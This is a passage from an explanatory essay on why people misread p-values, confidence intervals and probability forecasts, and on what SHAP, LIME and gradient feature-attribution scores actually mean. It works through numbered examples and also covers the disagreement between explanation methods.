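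Amoretti and De Martini (2026), in *Analogies and differences between the logic behind statistical hypothesis testing*, still recommend teaching the comparison between hypothesis tests and proofs, together with its limits. Unlike a proof, a test may give a different result when repeated. In their example of a trial with 72 patients in each group, the test has 75% power, so an identical repeat would miss the real effect a quarter of the time. Rejecting the null hypothesis also leaves several explanations open. A link between violence and video games could arise because games cause violence, because violent people like such games, or because something else increases both. But they also write at one point that improbable data lead to the conclusion that the null hypothesis "is false", which is the step that fails in the Congress example.

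Training seems to stop people from treating a significance test as proof, but not from thinking it gives the probability that a hypothesis is true. Hardly any of the psychologists in Oakes's study mistook the test for proof, but most thought they could deduce the probability of the experimental hypothesis from it.

### Answering an easier question

In his 2002 Nobel lecture, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described a more general process, which he and Shane Frederick called attribute substitution. When people have to judge something that doesn't come readily to mind, they often judge something related that comes to mind more easily, without noticing the switch. For example, someone estimating what share of long-distance relationships end within a year may instead judge how easily they can think of quick breakups.

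Kahneman and Amos Tversky had tested this idea with a description of Tom W., an invented graduate student who was orderly, dull and fond of science fiction. One group ranked nine fields of study by how much Tom resembled a typical student in each. Another group estimated how many students each field had. The researchers had written the description to fit the smaller fields, so the fields Tom resembled most tended to be those estimated to have fewer students (a correlation of −0.65). A third group, of psychology graduate students, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. They knew that the description rested on unreliable personality tests, so they should have relied mostly on the size of the fields. Instead, their ranking almost matched the ranking by resemblance, with a correlation of 0.97.

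The inverse probability error looks similar. To judge how probable a hypothesis is, a reader needs to know how plausible it was before the study. Articles rarely give a number for that, but they do report the p-value. As with Tom W., the reader uses the information given and neglects the base rate. The comparison is only suggestive, because the experiments in Kahneman's lecture did not involve p-values.

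Attribute substitution could also explain why more than half of the statistics teachers in Haller and Krauss's study accepted the statement about the risk of a wrong decision but rejected the equivalent one about the probability of the null hypothesis. Kahneman holds that people who substitute one question for another are not confused about the original question, and that they correct or abandon their answer if they notice the switch. The second wording may have made the switch easier to notice. If so, a remedy should supply the right definition and also make visible the mismatch between the question asked and the one answered.

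The belief that significant results will repeat may come from a different intuition, that small samples closely resemble the population. In a 1971 study that Cohen recounts, Tversky and Kahneman questioned audiences at two psychology meetings, and this intuition led most people to expect a significant result to appear again in a small sample. In a 2012 study included in a review by Lytsy and colleagues, 360 researchers who had published in leading journals predicted the p-values of repeated experiments, and the ranges they gave were far too narrow. If a study gives p = 0.05 and a reader knows nothing else about the effect, an identical repeat will give a p-value above 0.2 about 30% of the time and below 0.001 about 17% of the time.

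### Textbooks and rituals

Some people never learned the correct definition. In *Failing Grade*, Cassidy, Dimova and colleagues (2019) examined 30 introductory psychology textbooks, including the best-selling ones in the United States and Canada. Of those that defined or explained statistical significance, 89% did so incorrectly. The most common error was the claim that a significant result has less than a 5% likelihood of being due to chance. Students who repeat this may be "accurately recalling incorrect pedagogy" (Cassidy and colleagues, quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *Textbook Analysis Uncovers Erroneous Explanations of Statistical Significance*). They suggest that textbook authors could leave significance out of introductory books and that teachers could wait until the first statistics course to teach it.

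Some statistics textbooks also contain the inverse probability error. Oakes caught Cohen making it, and Cohen later found it in books by several distinguished authors, often alongside the correct definition, as if the two were interchangeable.

*Statistical Rituals* (Gigerenzer, 2018) traces the error in textbooks to what psychologists wanted from statistics. In the United States in the 1930s, much of their funding came from educational administrators, who wanted to know whether a new teaching method worked better on average. Fisher's test seemed to answer this objectively, without requiring judgment, and textbook writers then turned it into the null ritual. German psychologists, who felt less pressure to prove that their work was useful, adopted the new methods much later. On this account, the whole profession made the mistake Cohen attributed to individual researchers, which was to interpret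 a statistic as the answer they wanted.

Gigerenzer thinks many researchers sincerely believe in the ritual of statistical testing. He accepts that incentives matter, but doubts that bad practice comes only from researchers who understand the tests well enough and exploit them to get published. In studies with 839 academic psychologists and 991 students, 20% of those who taught statistics, 39% of other professors and lecturers, and 66% of students wrongly believed that a p-value of 0.01 meant a 99% chance of a successful repeat. Incentives alone would not produce this belief.

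Gigerenzer also argues that researchers who cared only about getting significant results should design studies with high power, but power in psychology has stayed low for about fifty years. This argument is less convincing because low power can suit a cynical researcher. Someone who runs five small studies of a real effect, each with 50% power, has a 97% chance of at least one significant result to publish.

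According to UC Irvine's *Has The Replication Crisis Led to Better Methods?* (2025), the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder believes the reforms that followed the failed replications of the 2010s have also become rituals, and that these new rituals do little to improve inference.

### Misleading words

In ordinary English, "significance" means importance, but a statistically significant result need not be important. Psychologists know this, but Cohen observed that they often seem to forget it between an article's results section and its discussion. Greenland and colleagues point out that statisticians also use "null" and "confidence" in ways that conflict with their everyday meanings.

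The word "significant" can affect how large readers think an effect is. In a 2015 Austrian study that Lytsy and colleagues describe, 214 psychology students estimated the size of effects knowing only whether the results were significant. They associated significant results with large effects and non-significant ones with almost no effect. This is partly reasonable, because among studies of the same size, significant results tend to have larger estimated effects. But a very large study can make a tiny effect significant, as with the coin that landed heads 5,100 times in 10,000 tosses.

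The word "confidence" may cause a different error. In everyday life, someone who says the time is between 5:10 and 5:15 sounds more confident than someone who says it is between four and six. Kalinowski and colleagues suspect that this everyday meaning explains why some of their students wrongly made intervals shorter for a higher confidence level. In an earlier study, 73% of first-year students made the same mistake. The explanation is plausible, but Kalinowski and colleagues did not test it by giving some students a different word.

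Vocabulary cannot explain everything. "P-value" has no everyday meaning that could mislead anyone, and people misread it at least as badly.

### A 30% chance of what?

Weather forecasts are a useful comparison, because a chance of rain involves no null hypothesis and little technical vocabulary. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, surveyed 750 people in public places in New York, Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens. They asked which of three statements best described the forecast "There is a 30% chance of rain tomorrow", and which was the least appropriate:

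- It will rain tomorrow in 30% of the region.
- It will rain tomorrow for 30% of the time.
- It will rain on 30% of the days like tomorrow.

Meteorologists mean the last of these, that when the weather conditions are like today's, at least a trace of rain falls the next day in three out of ten cases. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose this answer, but only between a fifth and a third of the people in each European city did. The Europeans preferred "30% of the time" and judged the meteorologists' meaning the least appropriate of the three. The Europeans' reading implies that it will certainly rain and that only the duration is in question.

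Most people correctly restated 30% as "3 in 10" or as odds of 7 to 3 against rain, but they disagreed about what the 30% was a share of. A few New Yorkers and Berliners thought that three out of ten meteorologists expected rain, and one woman in Berlin thought that 30 out of 100 clouds would be black.

Gigerenzer and colleagues blame the missing reference class, the set of cases that a percentage refers to. They describe a psychiatrist who told patients they had a 30–50% chance of developing a sexual problem from the antidepressant Prozac. The psychiatrist meant that three to five of every ten patients would have one, but many patients thought something would go wrong in 30–50% of their sexual encounters. Patients became less anxious when the psychiatrist started expressing the risk as a number of patients.

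People learned little from experience with forecasts. Dutch forecasters had given the public chances of rain since 1975, but few people in Amsterdam chose the intended meaning. Across all five cities, the correlation between choosing it and the share of their life a person had lived with such forecasts was only 0.2. Official explanations could add to the confusion. The Dutch weather service's website, for example, described the percentage as the forecaster's degree of certainty, then listed how many regions would get rain at each level.

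The survey may exaggerate the confusion. Someone who understood the forecast could have rejected "It will rain on 30% of the days like tomorrow" because the wording is odd. Many people wrote that there was a 3 in 10 chance of rain, which is hard to fault. In a 1980 study in Oregon with different wording, only 3% of 79 people chose the "time" reading and 3% the "area" reading. Most made a subtler mistake, taking the forecast to be about rain somewhere in the area instead of at any one point. The journalist Sharon Begley describes a later study of 450 students by Susan Joslyn, who said that about half of people know what such a forecast means.

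The errors also had little effect on what people said they would do. On average, those who chose the intended meaning said they would take an umbrella on a one-hour errand once the chance of rain reached about 56%, compared with 54% for those who chose the "time" reading and 51% for those who chose the "region" reading. Jared LeClerc, in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, cites research in which people without special training used probabilities in forecasts effectively. They can do this without knowing the exact definition because a higher percentage is a stronger reason to take an umbrella under any of the three readings.

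The rain forecast is still a clear case of the problem that worries Bordt and colleagues, because it gives a percentage without stating what it refers to, and listeners fill in their own interpretation. The definition of a p-value states exactly what it is a probability of, but readers replace this with something they would rather know. Stating more clearly what the number means should therefore help more with rain forecasts than with p-values. Gigerenzer and colleagues propose adding a sentence to the forecast explaining what the percentage refers to. They expect this to reduce errors easily but did not test it.

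### Can any reading be foolproof?

Greenland and colleagues are less hopeful about statistical tests and confidence intervals. They argue that no interpretation of these statistics is simple, intuitive, correct and foolproof all at once.

Reading a p-value of 0.05 as a 5% chance that the result is a fluke is intuitive but wrong. The full definition of a p-value is correct, but readers have to keep a long list of assumptions in mind. Saying that the data fit the model poorly is short and correct, but it does not show which part of the model is wrong, and many readers will assume it is the null hypothesis.

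This is a judgment by experienced statisticians, and a single good counterexample would refute it, but it fits well with Kahneman's account. The correct reading takes sustained attention, and readers always have an easier one available when their attention slips. If Greenland and colleagues are right, we shouldn't expect a change of format to eliminate errors, and the practical question is how many it prevents.

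### Intervals in place of tests

The most common proposal is to report confidence intervals instead of significance tests. In the earlier example, a drug lowered blood pressure by 5 points, a significant result. Suppose a second study finds a fall of 3 points, with a 95% interval from −0.9 to 6.9 and a p-value of 0.13. Readers told only that this result is not significant may conclude that the drug had no effect, but the interval shows that a fall of 6 points is also consistent with the data. Greenland and colleagues explain that the effect most compatible with the data is the one with a p-value of 1, which here is a fall of 3 points.

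In studies summarized by Lytsy and colleagues, Fiona Fidler tested whether Australian university students misread results less often when they saw confidence intervals instead of significance tests. The share who interpreted a non-significant result as "no effect" was 39% with significance tests and 13% with intervals. This mistake is serious because treating an inconclusive study as a negative one can lead people to abandon a treatment that works.

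Readers may also mistakenly think that two studies conflict because one is significant and the other is not. The two blood pressure studies differ in this way, but their results are only 2 points apart, and a test of that difference gives a p-value of 0.48. Coulson and colleagues asked 330 published researchers in psychology, behavioural neuroscience and medicine to compare a significant result with a non-significant one. Many interpreted the results poorly, whether they saw confidence intervals or significance tests. Among researchers who saw intervals, 94.7% of those who did not mention significance testing correctly judged the results to be similar, compared with 40.0% of those who did mention it. A smaller study of 50 academic psychologists showed the same pattern.

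Everyone in the comparison between 94.7% and 40.0% saw intervals, so the difference does not measure the benefit of intervals. Researchers decided for themselves whether to think in terms of significance, and those who avoided it may have understood statistics better. The result still suggests that a new format helps less if readers use it to carry out the old significance test. This seems common. Kalinowski and colleagues cite an analysis of 145 written answers to an interval task, in which 44% of researchers brought in significance testing.

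In a 2012 experiment by Hoekstra and others, 66 doctoral students made fewer errors with confidence intervals than with p-values, and were less sure that an effect was real or would appear again. But their belief more often dropped suddenly around the conventional significance threshold when they saw intervals, which the researchers had not expected. Readers also make some errors that are specific to intervals. On balance, the evidence favours intervals for avoiding the "no effect" mistake, but gives less reason to expect that readers will understand what the 95% means.

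### Teaching with pictures and counts

Kalinowski and colleagues also tried to correct misconceptions during their 45-minute interviews with 24 students. Each student used a program that drew a bell curve over a confidence interval, a picture the researchers call a cat's eye, and could change the sample size and confidence level to see how the interval changed. The students held an average of 4.6 misconceptions before using the program and 2.0 at the end of the interview.

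The program worked well on errors that students could see on the screen, such as the belief that a larger sample makes an interval wider. It did little for errors about what an interval is, such as the belief that 95% of repeat averages will fall inside it. The study had no control group, and because the researchers counted the remaining errors in the same interview, it does not show how long the improvement lasted. The bell curve may also encourage students to read the interval as a 95% probability, a reading that Morey and colleagues reject.

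Explaining the definition directly may not be enough either. In *Are You Taking the P?*, psychology students watched a video meant to correct one misconception about p-values by explaining the right interpretation in detail. Their scores on two measures of statistical knowledge suggested that the video had not worked. A single video is a weak test of teaching in general, but the result is consistent with the definitional errors that persisted with the cat's eye.

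Another approach is to use natural frequencies, which replace probabilities with counts of people. In an example from Cohen, about 2% of adults have schizophrenia, and a hypothetical test detects 95% of those who have it and clears 97% of those who do not. Most people find it hard to work out from these percentages how likely it is that someone who tests positive is healthy.

Counts make this much easier. Of 1,000 people, about 20 have schizophrenia, and nearly all of them test positive. Of the other 980, about 30 also test positive. So about 30 of the 50 people who test positive are healthy, which is 60%, although the test wrongly flags only 3% of healthy people. The counts already include the base rate, so it is harder to forget, and they make it clear that the 3% is a share of healthy people while the 60% is a share of people who test positive. The psychologist Raymond Nickerson, quoted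 in a Maricopa Community Colleges course text, thought that many difficulties with significance tests come from failing to see that a p-value is a probability conditional on the null hypothesis being true. Counts show a condition as a group of people, such as the 980 who are healthy.

In 2017 Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs combined the results of many experiments with problems of this kind. On average, about 4% of people found the right answer when the problem used probabilities, and about 24% did when it used natural frequencies. About three-quarters of people still got it wrong with natural frequencies.

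Natural frequencies are also harder to use with p-values than with medical tests. Doctors may know how common a disease is, but researchers rarely know what share of the hypotheses in their field are true. The earlier table of 1,000 hypotheses can help students understand the error, but researchers cannot use it to calculate the probability that the hypothesis in a real study is true.

### Compatibility and surprise

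Other proposals keep the mathematics and change the words or the scale. Lytsy and colleagues describe a suggestion to replace "confidence" and "significance" with "compatibility" and "surprise". A compatibility interval has the same limits as a confidence interval, but the new name describes it as the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, if the model's assumptions hold. This is a more modest claim than 95% confidence that the true value lies inside.

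Sander Greenland and other statisticians also propose converting the p-value into a surprise value, or S-value, using the formula

s = −log₂(p).

The unit is the bit, and one bit is as surprising as heads on a single toss of a fair coin. The probability of s heads in a row is (1/2)ˢ, so the formula converts a p-value into the number of heads in a row that would be equally improbable. That number is exactly 2 for p = 0.25, 4.3 for p = 0.05 and 7.6 for p = 0.005. A result that just reaches significance at the 0.05 level is therefore a little more surprising than four heads in a row, and few people would accuse someone of using a trick coin on that evidence.

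A value of 4.3 on this scale cannot be a probability, so nobody can mistake it directly for the probability that the null hypothesis is true. The scale also makes the 0.05 threshold look less important. P-values of 0.049 and 0.051 correspond to 4.35 and 4.29 bits, and it would be strange to believe in a drug at the first value and dismiss it at the second. A 95% compatibility interval contains the values against which the data provide less than about 4.3 bits of information.

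But the S-value contains the same information as the p-value, so it still does not answer the question Cohen thought researchers were asking. In the earlier HIV example, a positive test has an S-value of 13.3 bits, about as surprising as 13 heads in a row. A reader could easily take that as near-proof of infection, although the chance of infection is only about 50%. "Surprise" is also an everyday word, and might mislead people as "significance" did.

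The studies in Lytsy and colleagues' review concern conventional tests and intervals, so they cannot show whether people understand the new terms better. The closest evidence comes from García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana's first-year students, who seemed to be guessing even though one of the statements used the word "compatible". This suggests that the word does not help people who do not know what an interval is. It is weak evidence about how well people would understand "compatibility" if they had learned the term from the start.

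### The question before the number

Clinical trials have a different safeguard, which applies before anyone collects data. An estimand is the exact quantity that a study is meant to determine. In 2019 the International Council for Harmonisation, which develops common guidelines for drug regulators and companies, adopted a framework that asks researchers to state the estimand first and then choose a method to estimate it. They have to specify:

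1. the treatments they will compare;
2. the patients the answer is about;
3. the outcome they will measure for each patient;
4. how they will handle events such as patients stopping the treatment;
5. the summary they will use to compare the groups, such as a difference in averages.

Researchers used to leave the fourth item vague more often than the others. Suppose 100 patients take a new blood pressure drug and 100 take a placebo. In the drug group, 80 patients keep taking the drug, and their blood pressure falls by 10 points on average. The other 20 stop because of side effects, and their blood pressure does not change. In the placebo group, everyone continues, and the average fall is 2 points.

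The size of the drug's effect depends on what researchers want to know. To measure what happens when doctors prescribe it, they count all 100 patients. The average fall is 8 points, so the effect is 6 points. If everybody kept taking the drug, the effect would be 8 points, assuming that the 20 who stopped would have responded like the rest. Researchers could also count stopping as a failure and compare how many patients in each group stay on treatment and reach a healthy blood pressure. If 60 patients in the drug group and 30 in the placebo group do so, the difference is 30 percentage points.

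All three answers are correct. A health service deciding whether to pay for the drug probably wants the first, and a patient who already knows they tolerate it may want the second. If an article reports only that the drug lowers blood pressure by 8 points, the health service may read this as the effect of prescribing it, much as people in Milan took a 30% chance of rain to mean rain for 30% of the day.

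Stating the estimand also prevents researchers from choosing the question after seeing which answer looks best. It would clear up much of the confusion over hazard ratios, because they would have to decide in advance whether they wanted a ratio of hazards or a difference in survival at five years.

The framework governs how researchers design and analyse trials, so it helps readers only if somebody repeats the trial's question next to the result. It also leaves the p-value and the interval as they were, so a doctor who knows exactly which effect a trial estimated can still misread p = 0.01 as a 1% chance that the drug does nothing.

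## Do the outputs of explanation algorithms have an interpretation?

Researchers who run drug trials now state their question before they choose a method, but Bordt and colleagues complain that papers on explanation algorithms usually skip this step. They say a typical paper stresses the importance of explainability, then presents derivations and experiments, and never discusses which question the new method answers. Much of their case depends on what a SHAP value means, because SHAP is one of the most popular methods of feature attribution.

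### Computing a SHAP value

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which adapts a formula that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings among its members. The features take the place of the members, and the amount to divide is the difference between the model's output for one input and its average output.

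The calculation starts by assigning each set of features S a value v(S), which is the output one would expect from the model if one knew only the values of the features in S. If S is empty, v(S) is the average output over the population. If S contains every feature, v(S) is the model's actual output for this input.

The next step is to put the features in some order and reveal them one at a time. Each feature's contribution is the change in v when its turn comes. The contribution can depend on the order, because a feature may matter more or less once we know the others, so SHAP averages it over all possible orders. For a model with d features, the SHAP value of feature i is

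φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before feature i. With three features, a given feature comes first in a third of the orders, last in a third, and second, after a particular other feature, in a sixth.

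### Two decisive features that score zero

Consider a model with two features, x₁ and x₂. Each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the other, and the model's outputs are as follows:

| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | 3 | 0 |
| x₁ = 1 | 0 | 1 |

To explain the output for the input (1, 1), we need the value of four sets:

- With no features known, v is the average of all four outputs, (3 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4 = 1.
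- With only x₁ = 1 known, the output is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so v = 0.5.
- With only x₂ = 1 known, v is also 0.5.
- With both known, v is the actual output, 1.

There are two possible orders:

| | Contribution of x₁ | Contribution of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ revealed first | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 | 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 |
| x₂ revealed first | 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 0 | 0 |

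Both SHAP values are zero. But if x₁ changes from 1 to 0, the output falls from 1 to 0, and the same happens if x₂ changes. Someone who took the zeros to mean that neither feature matters would be wrong.

The zeros arise because each feature's effects cancel across the two orders. Learning that x₁ is 1 rules out the output of 3, which lowers the expected output. Learning that x₂ is also 1 then raises it again. The roles reverse when x₂ is learned first.

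A different way of averaging would still give both features a score of zero if it met two requirements. The first is that the scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output, which is zero for (1, 1). The second is that interchangeable features get the same score, and the two features are interchangeable here. The zeros correctly describe how the features account for that difference, but it would be wrong to conclude from them that changing a feature would not change the output.

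*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) gives a general proof that a feature relevant to a prediction can have a Shapley value of zero while an irrelevant feature in the same prediction has a nonzero one. The paper concludes that we should expect these values to mislead decision makers. This follows if decision makers want to know which features are relevant in the paper's sense, but it is less clear if they want to know why a prediction differs from the average.

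### What to assume about unknown features

The features in the example were independent. When features are dependent, as they usually are in real data, v(S) can be defined in two ways. Suppose we know only that a patient is 43. To get the model's expected output, we could average its output over the blood pressures of 43-year-olds, which gives the observational version of SHAP. Or we could average over the blood pressures of the whole population, as if someone had set the age to 43 and left everything else alone, which gives the interventional version.

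*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows the difference between the interventional and observational versions with a small model. Its two features are always equal, either both 0 or both 1, and its output is x₁. The average output is 0.5 and the output for the input (1, 1) is 1, so the difference of 0.5 is divided between the features. In the interventional version, setting x₂ to 1 does not change the expected output, because the model ignores x₂, so x₁ gets 0.5 and x₂ gets 0. In the observational version, learning that x₂ is 1 reveals that x₁ is 1 too. Whichever feature comes first therefore gets the whole 0.5, and averaging over the two orders gives each feature 0.25.

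Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values observationally. Because these are hard to compute, they proposed approximating them by treating the features as independent, which produces interventional values. Janzing and colleagues argue that SHAP values should have been defined as the interventional values, because a feature the model never uses should get no credit.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues, including both inventors of SHAP, replied in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the choice depends on the purpose. A rejected loan applicant wants to know about the bank's model, so the interventional version is better. A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response wants to learn about the disease, and uses a model only as a means to that end. For this purpose, Chen and colleagues prefer the observational version, which also gives credit to informative genes that the model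 left out.

They tested both cases. For loans, they trained a logistic regression to predict default, then moved each applicant's features to the population average one by one, starting with those SHAP ranked highest. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This is weak evidence, because in a logistic regression the interventional value is exactly the change in the log odds from moving a feature to its average, so the result was close to guaranteed.

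The gene experiment was a better test. It used real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The observational ranking found more of the 40 than the interventional one. Part of the reason was the type of model, which tends to use only a few genes from a group of correlated ones. With a model that spreads its weight over correlated genes, the interventional ranking no longer had this disadvantage.

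Both versions have drawbacks, and Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice a catch-22. The interventional version combines values that never occur together, such as an age of 20 with 30 years of smoking. The model's training data included no such people, but its outputs for them still enter the average.

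The observational version avoids impossible people but requires a second model of how the features are related. Its results can also change when someone adds a redundant feature. Suppose that A and B are independent, each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the output is A × B. For the input (1, 1), both have a SHAP value of 0.375. If someone adds C, an exact copy of B, to the list of features, the formula in Kumar and colleagues gives 0.417 to A and 0.167 each to B and C. A's value is now two and a half times B's, although every prediction is the same.

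*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) states that the two definitions of v agree only when all the features are independent. Features in most real data are dependent, so "the SHAP value for age" is incomplete unless we say which definition was used, just as "a 30% chance of rain" is incomplete without a reference class.

### Do the axioms supply a meaning?

Supporters of SHAP often appeal to the conditions, or axioms, behind Shapley's formula. In the terms used earlier, this is an argument by derivation. It works well for Shapley's original problem. Suppose that one consultant would earn $20,000 alone, another would earn $40,000 alone, and together they earn $100,000. The first adds $20,000 if she comes first and $60,000 if she comes second, which averages $40,000. The second adds $80,000 or $40,000, which averages $60,000. These are their Shapley values, and no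 other rule meets all of the following conditions:

1. The shares add up to the total.
2. Two members who always add the same amount get the same share.
3. A member who never adds anything gets nothing.
4. If the group takes on two projects, each member's share of the combined earnings is the sum of their shares in the two projects.

People had an idea of a fair share long before game theory, and the first three conditions are plausible parts of it. The first is unavoidable because the $100,000 has to go to somebody.

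An explanation of a prediction does not have to divide it among the features. Suppose a bank lends only to people who have both a steady income and a clean credit history. If an applicant is approved, it would be natural to say that each feature mattered completely, since the bank would have refused the loan without it. A method whose scores must add up to a fixed total has to give each feature only part of that total. This requirement comes from the problem of sharing out money, not from the question of which features mattered.

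The fourth condition, additivity, is the most doubtful. Kumar and colleagues quote Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein's game theory textbook, which describes it as "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent" as the others. Without it, other rules are possible, including one that gives an equal share to every feature that has any effect. That rule would be useless for a linear model, where some features plainly count for more than others, so there is good reason to require additivity in that case.

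But Kumar and colleagues show that SHAP behaves like the useless rule when a model multiplies its features. If the features are independent and each averages zero, every feature gets the same SHAP value, whatever its size. For the input (1, 2, 6), the output is 12 and each feature gets 4. Someone deciding which feature to change would learn nothing from these equal values. Raising the 1 to 2 doubles the output to 24, while raising the 6 to 7 only brings it to 14. One could defend the equal values because replacing any of the three features with its average of zero would make the output zero.

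Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) raise a more basic problem in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. The conditions apply to v, the value of a set of features, but users care about the model f. Shapley's theorem establishes a unique way to divide the total once someone has chosen v, but it doesn't determine which v to choose, and different choices give very different scores.

Shapley's rules give no credit to a member who adds nothing, but in the observational version, a feature that the model ignores can still change v, so it can get credit without breaking those rules. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients, and the model used only three of the ten features. Observational SHAP values, computed directly from the training data, were not zero for the other seven.

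Computing them this way can also give every feature the same score. If no one else in the data has exactly the same age, weight or blood pressure as a patient, any one of these numbers identifies that patient. The first feature revealed then gets all the credit, and averaging over the orders makes the scores equal. Tiny random noise in the measurements is enough to cause this.

Sundararajan and Najmi also found a gap in Lundberg and Lee's proof that only SHAP has three properties: the scores add up to the output, missing features get a score of zero, and a feature's score does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. A method that always reveals the features in one fixed order also has all three. Suppose a model multiplies three features that are almost always 0. When the output is 1, the fixed-order method gives nearly all the credit to whichever feature is revealed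 last, while SHAP gives a third to each. Ruling out this method requires a further condition, that features with equal contributions get equal scores.

Different conditions can also single out different methods. Suppose the output is (x₁ + x₂)³, the input is (5, 1), and the baseline is (0, 0). The output is 216 higher at the input than at the baseline, and each method divides this difference between the two features. A version of Shapley's formula that replaces unknown features with their baseline values gives 170 to x₁ and 46 to x₂. Another method, integrated gradients, gives 180 and 36. Sundararajan and Najmi show that each is the only method to satisfy a certain list of conditions, and the lists differ in a single item. The first list requires that if the output never falls when a feature rises, the feature's score doesn't fall either. The second instead requires that when the output depends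 only on the sum of the features, the scores are proportional to the features, here 5 to 1.

Both requirements sound reasonable, and the idea of an important feature doesn't favour either one. With Cox's theorem about degrees of belief, people can argue about whether rational beliefs must meet each condition. It is hard to see what an argument about these two requirements would be about until somebody says what the scores are for.

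### Additive models

The best defence of SHAP does not depend on the axioms. In an additive model, the output is a sum of terms that each depend on one feature:

f(x) = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + g_d(x_d).

Under the interventional version, learning feature i replaces the population average of its term with the term's actual value. The change is the same in every order, so averaging over the orders makes no difference, and

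φᵢ = gᵢ(xᵢ) − the average of gᵢ over the population.

In the simple case of the earlier toy model, which adds 0.02 to the score for every year of age, the SHAP value has a clear meaning. A value of −0.22 for a 43-year-old means the score is 0.22 lower than it would be at the population's average age of 54.

Bordt and von Luxburg extended this result to models with interactions in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022). According to Jessica Hullman, who heard von Luxburg present the work in 2023, it uses a richer family of Shapley values, with separate scores for pairs, triples and larger groups of features. If the scores cover groups as large as the largest interaction in the model, they recover the model exactly.

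The model with outputs 3, 0, 0 and 1 shows what ordinary SHAP leaves out. For the input (1, 1), each feature alone lowers the expected output by 0.5, and their interaction raises it by 1. A reader could see from these three numbers that the features have strong effects. But SHAP gives half of the interaction to each feature, so each feature's SHAP value is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0.

In a model with 30 features, each SHAP value is an average over 2²⁹ (about 537 million) sets of other features, so it can hide far more interactions than in a model with few features. An exact list of all the interactions would be too long for anyone to read. Hullman concludes that SHAP provably does the right thing in simple models, where people hardly need an explanation, and that we can infer little from this about complex ones.

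Additivity does not make every question answerable either. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with a single feature, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average output is 0, so someone with x = 1, whose output is 2, has a SHAP value of 2. Because both their x and their output are above average, this person might try to raise x further. But 2 is the highest possible output, and raising x to 2 would lower the output to 1. The model has only one feature, so neither interactions nor feature order can cause this problem. The SHAP value correctly compares this person with the average, but that comparison doesn't show what would happen if x changed.

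Kumar and colleagues accept that one can read SHAP values as an answer to the question "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?", where E(f(x)) is the average output. But they object that people usually ask why something happened instead of what they expected to happen, and that the average may be an output no real person would get. These objections weaken the reading but don't refute it. For example, a mean age of 47 is still a usable point of comparison in a population where nobody is 47.

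### LIME and gradients

LIME, a method from 2016, makes many versions of the input with some features switched off, for example by deleting words from a sentence. It runs the model on each version, then fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to versions closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the scores. Lundberg and Lee proved that the same procedure produces SHAP values under a particular choice of weights, and called this version Kernel SHAP.

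Gradient methods use the slope of the model's output. The plain gradient measures how fast the output changes with each feature at the input. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over slightly noisy copies of the input. Gradient × input multiplies each slope by the feature's value. Integrated gradients averages each slope along a straight line from a baseline to the input, then multiplies it by the difference between the feature's values at the input and the baseline.

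These methods can differ even for a model that only squares one number. For f(x) = x² at x = 3, with a baseline of zero, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad both give 6, the slope at that point, which correctly describes the effect of a small change in x. Integrated gradients gives 9, which is the correct total change in the output between x = 0 and x = 3. Gradient × input gives 18, which would be the total change if the slope were 6 all the way from 0 to 3.

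### How much do the methods disagree?

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, asked 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies what they would count as a disagreement between explanations. 24 of them said that the raw scores from different methods are not comparable. They instead compared the top features, the order of those features, and whether each one raised or lowered the prediction. 22 said they almost always use several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

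The researchers then compared six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP, and the four gradient methods. One of their models was a neural network that used seven features to predict whether criminal defendants had a high or low risk score. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods' feature rankings were negatively correlated for several defendants, so features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. The methods disagreed more on a credit dataset with 20 features, and more still on news articles, where each word is a feature.

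Some of their measures need careful interpretation. With seven features, any two lists of the top five must have at least three in common, and two random lists would share 71% on average, so a high overlap is weak evidence of agreement. For news articles, the researchers measured the share of the top 11 words that held exactly the same position in both lists. It was below 10% for most pairs. But if the lists differ only in that one has a new word first and the others each one place lower, they share 10 of 11 words and this measure is zero. It therefore exaggerates the disagreement, though the other measures also showed a lot of disagreement for text.

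For images, agreement depended on which methods were compared. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which both scored patches of the image, agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which both scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001, so their rankings were almost unrelated.

Krishna and colleagues also asked 25 people, about half from universities and half from companies, to compare pairs of explanations for the defendants. In 68% of their answers, they said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. The researchers had picked examples with different levels of agreement, so this figure doesn't estimate how often methods disagree in practice.

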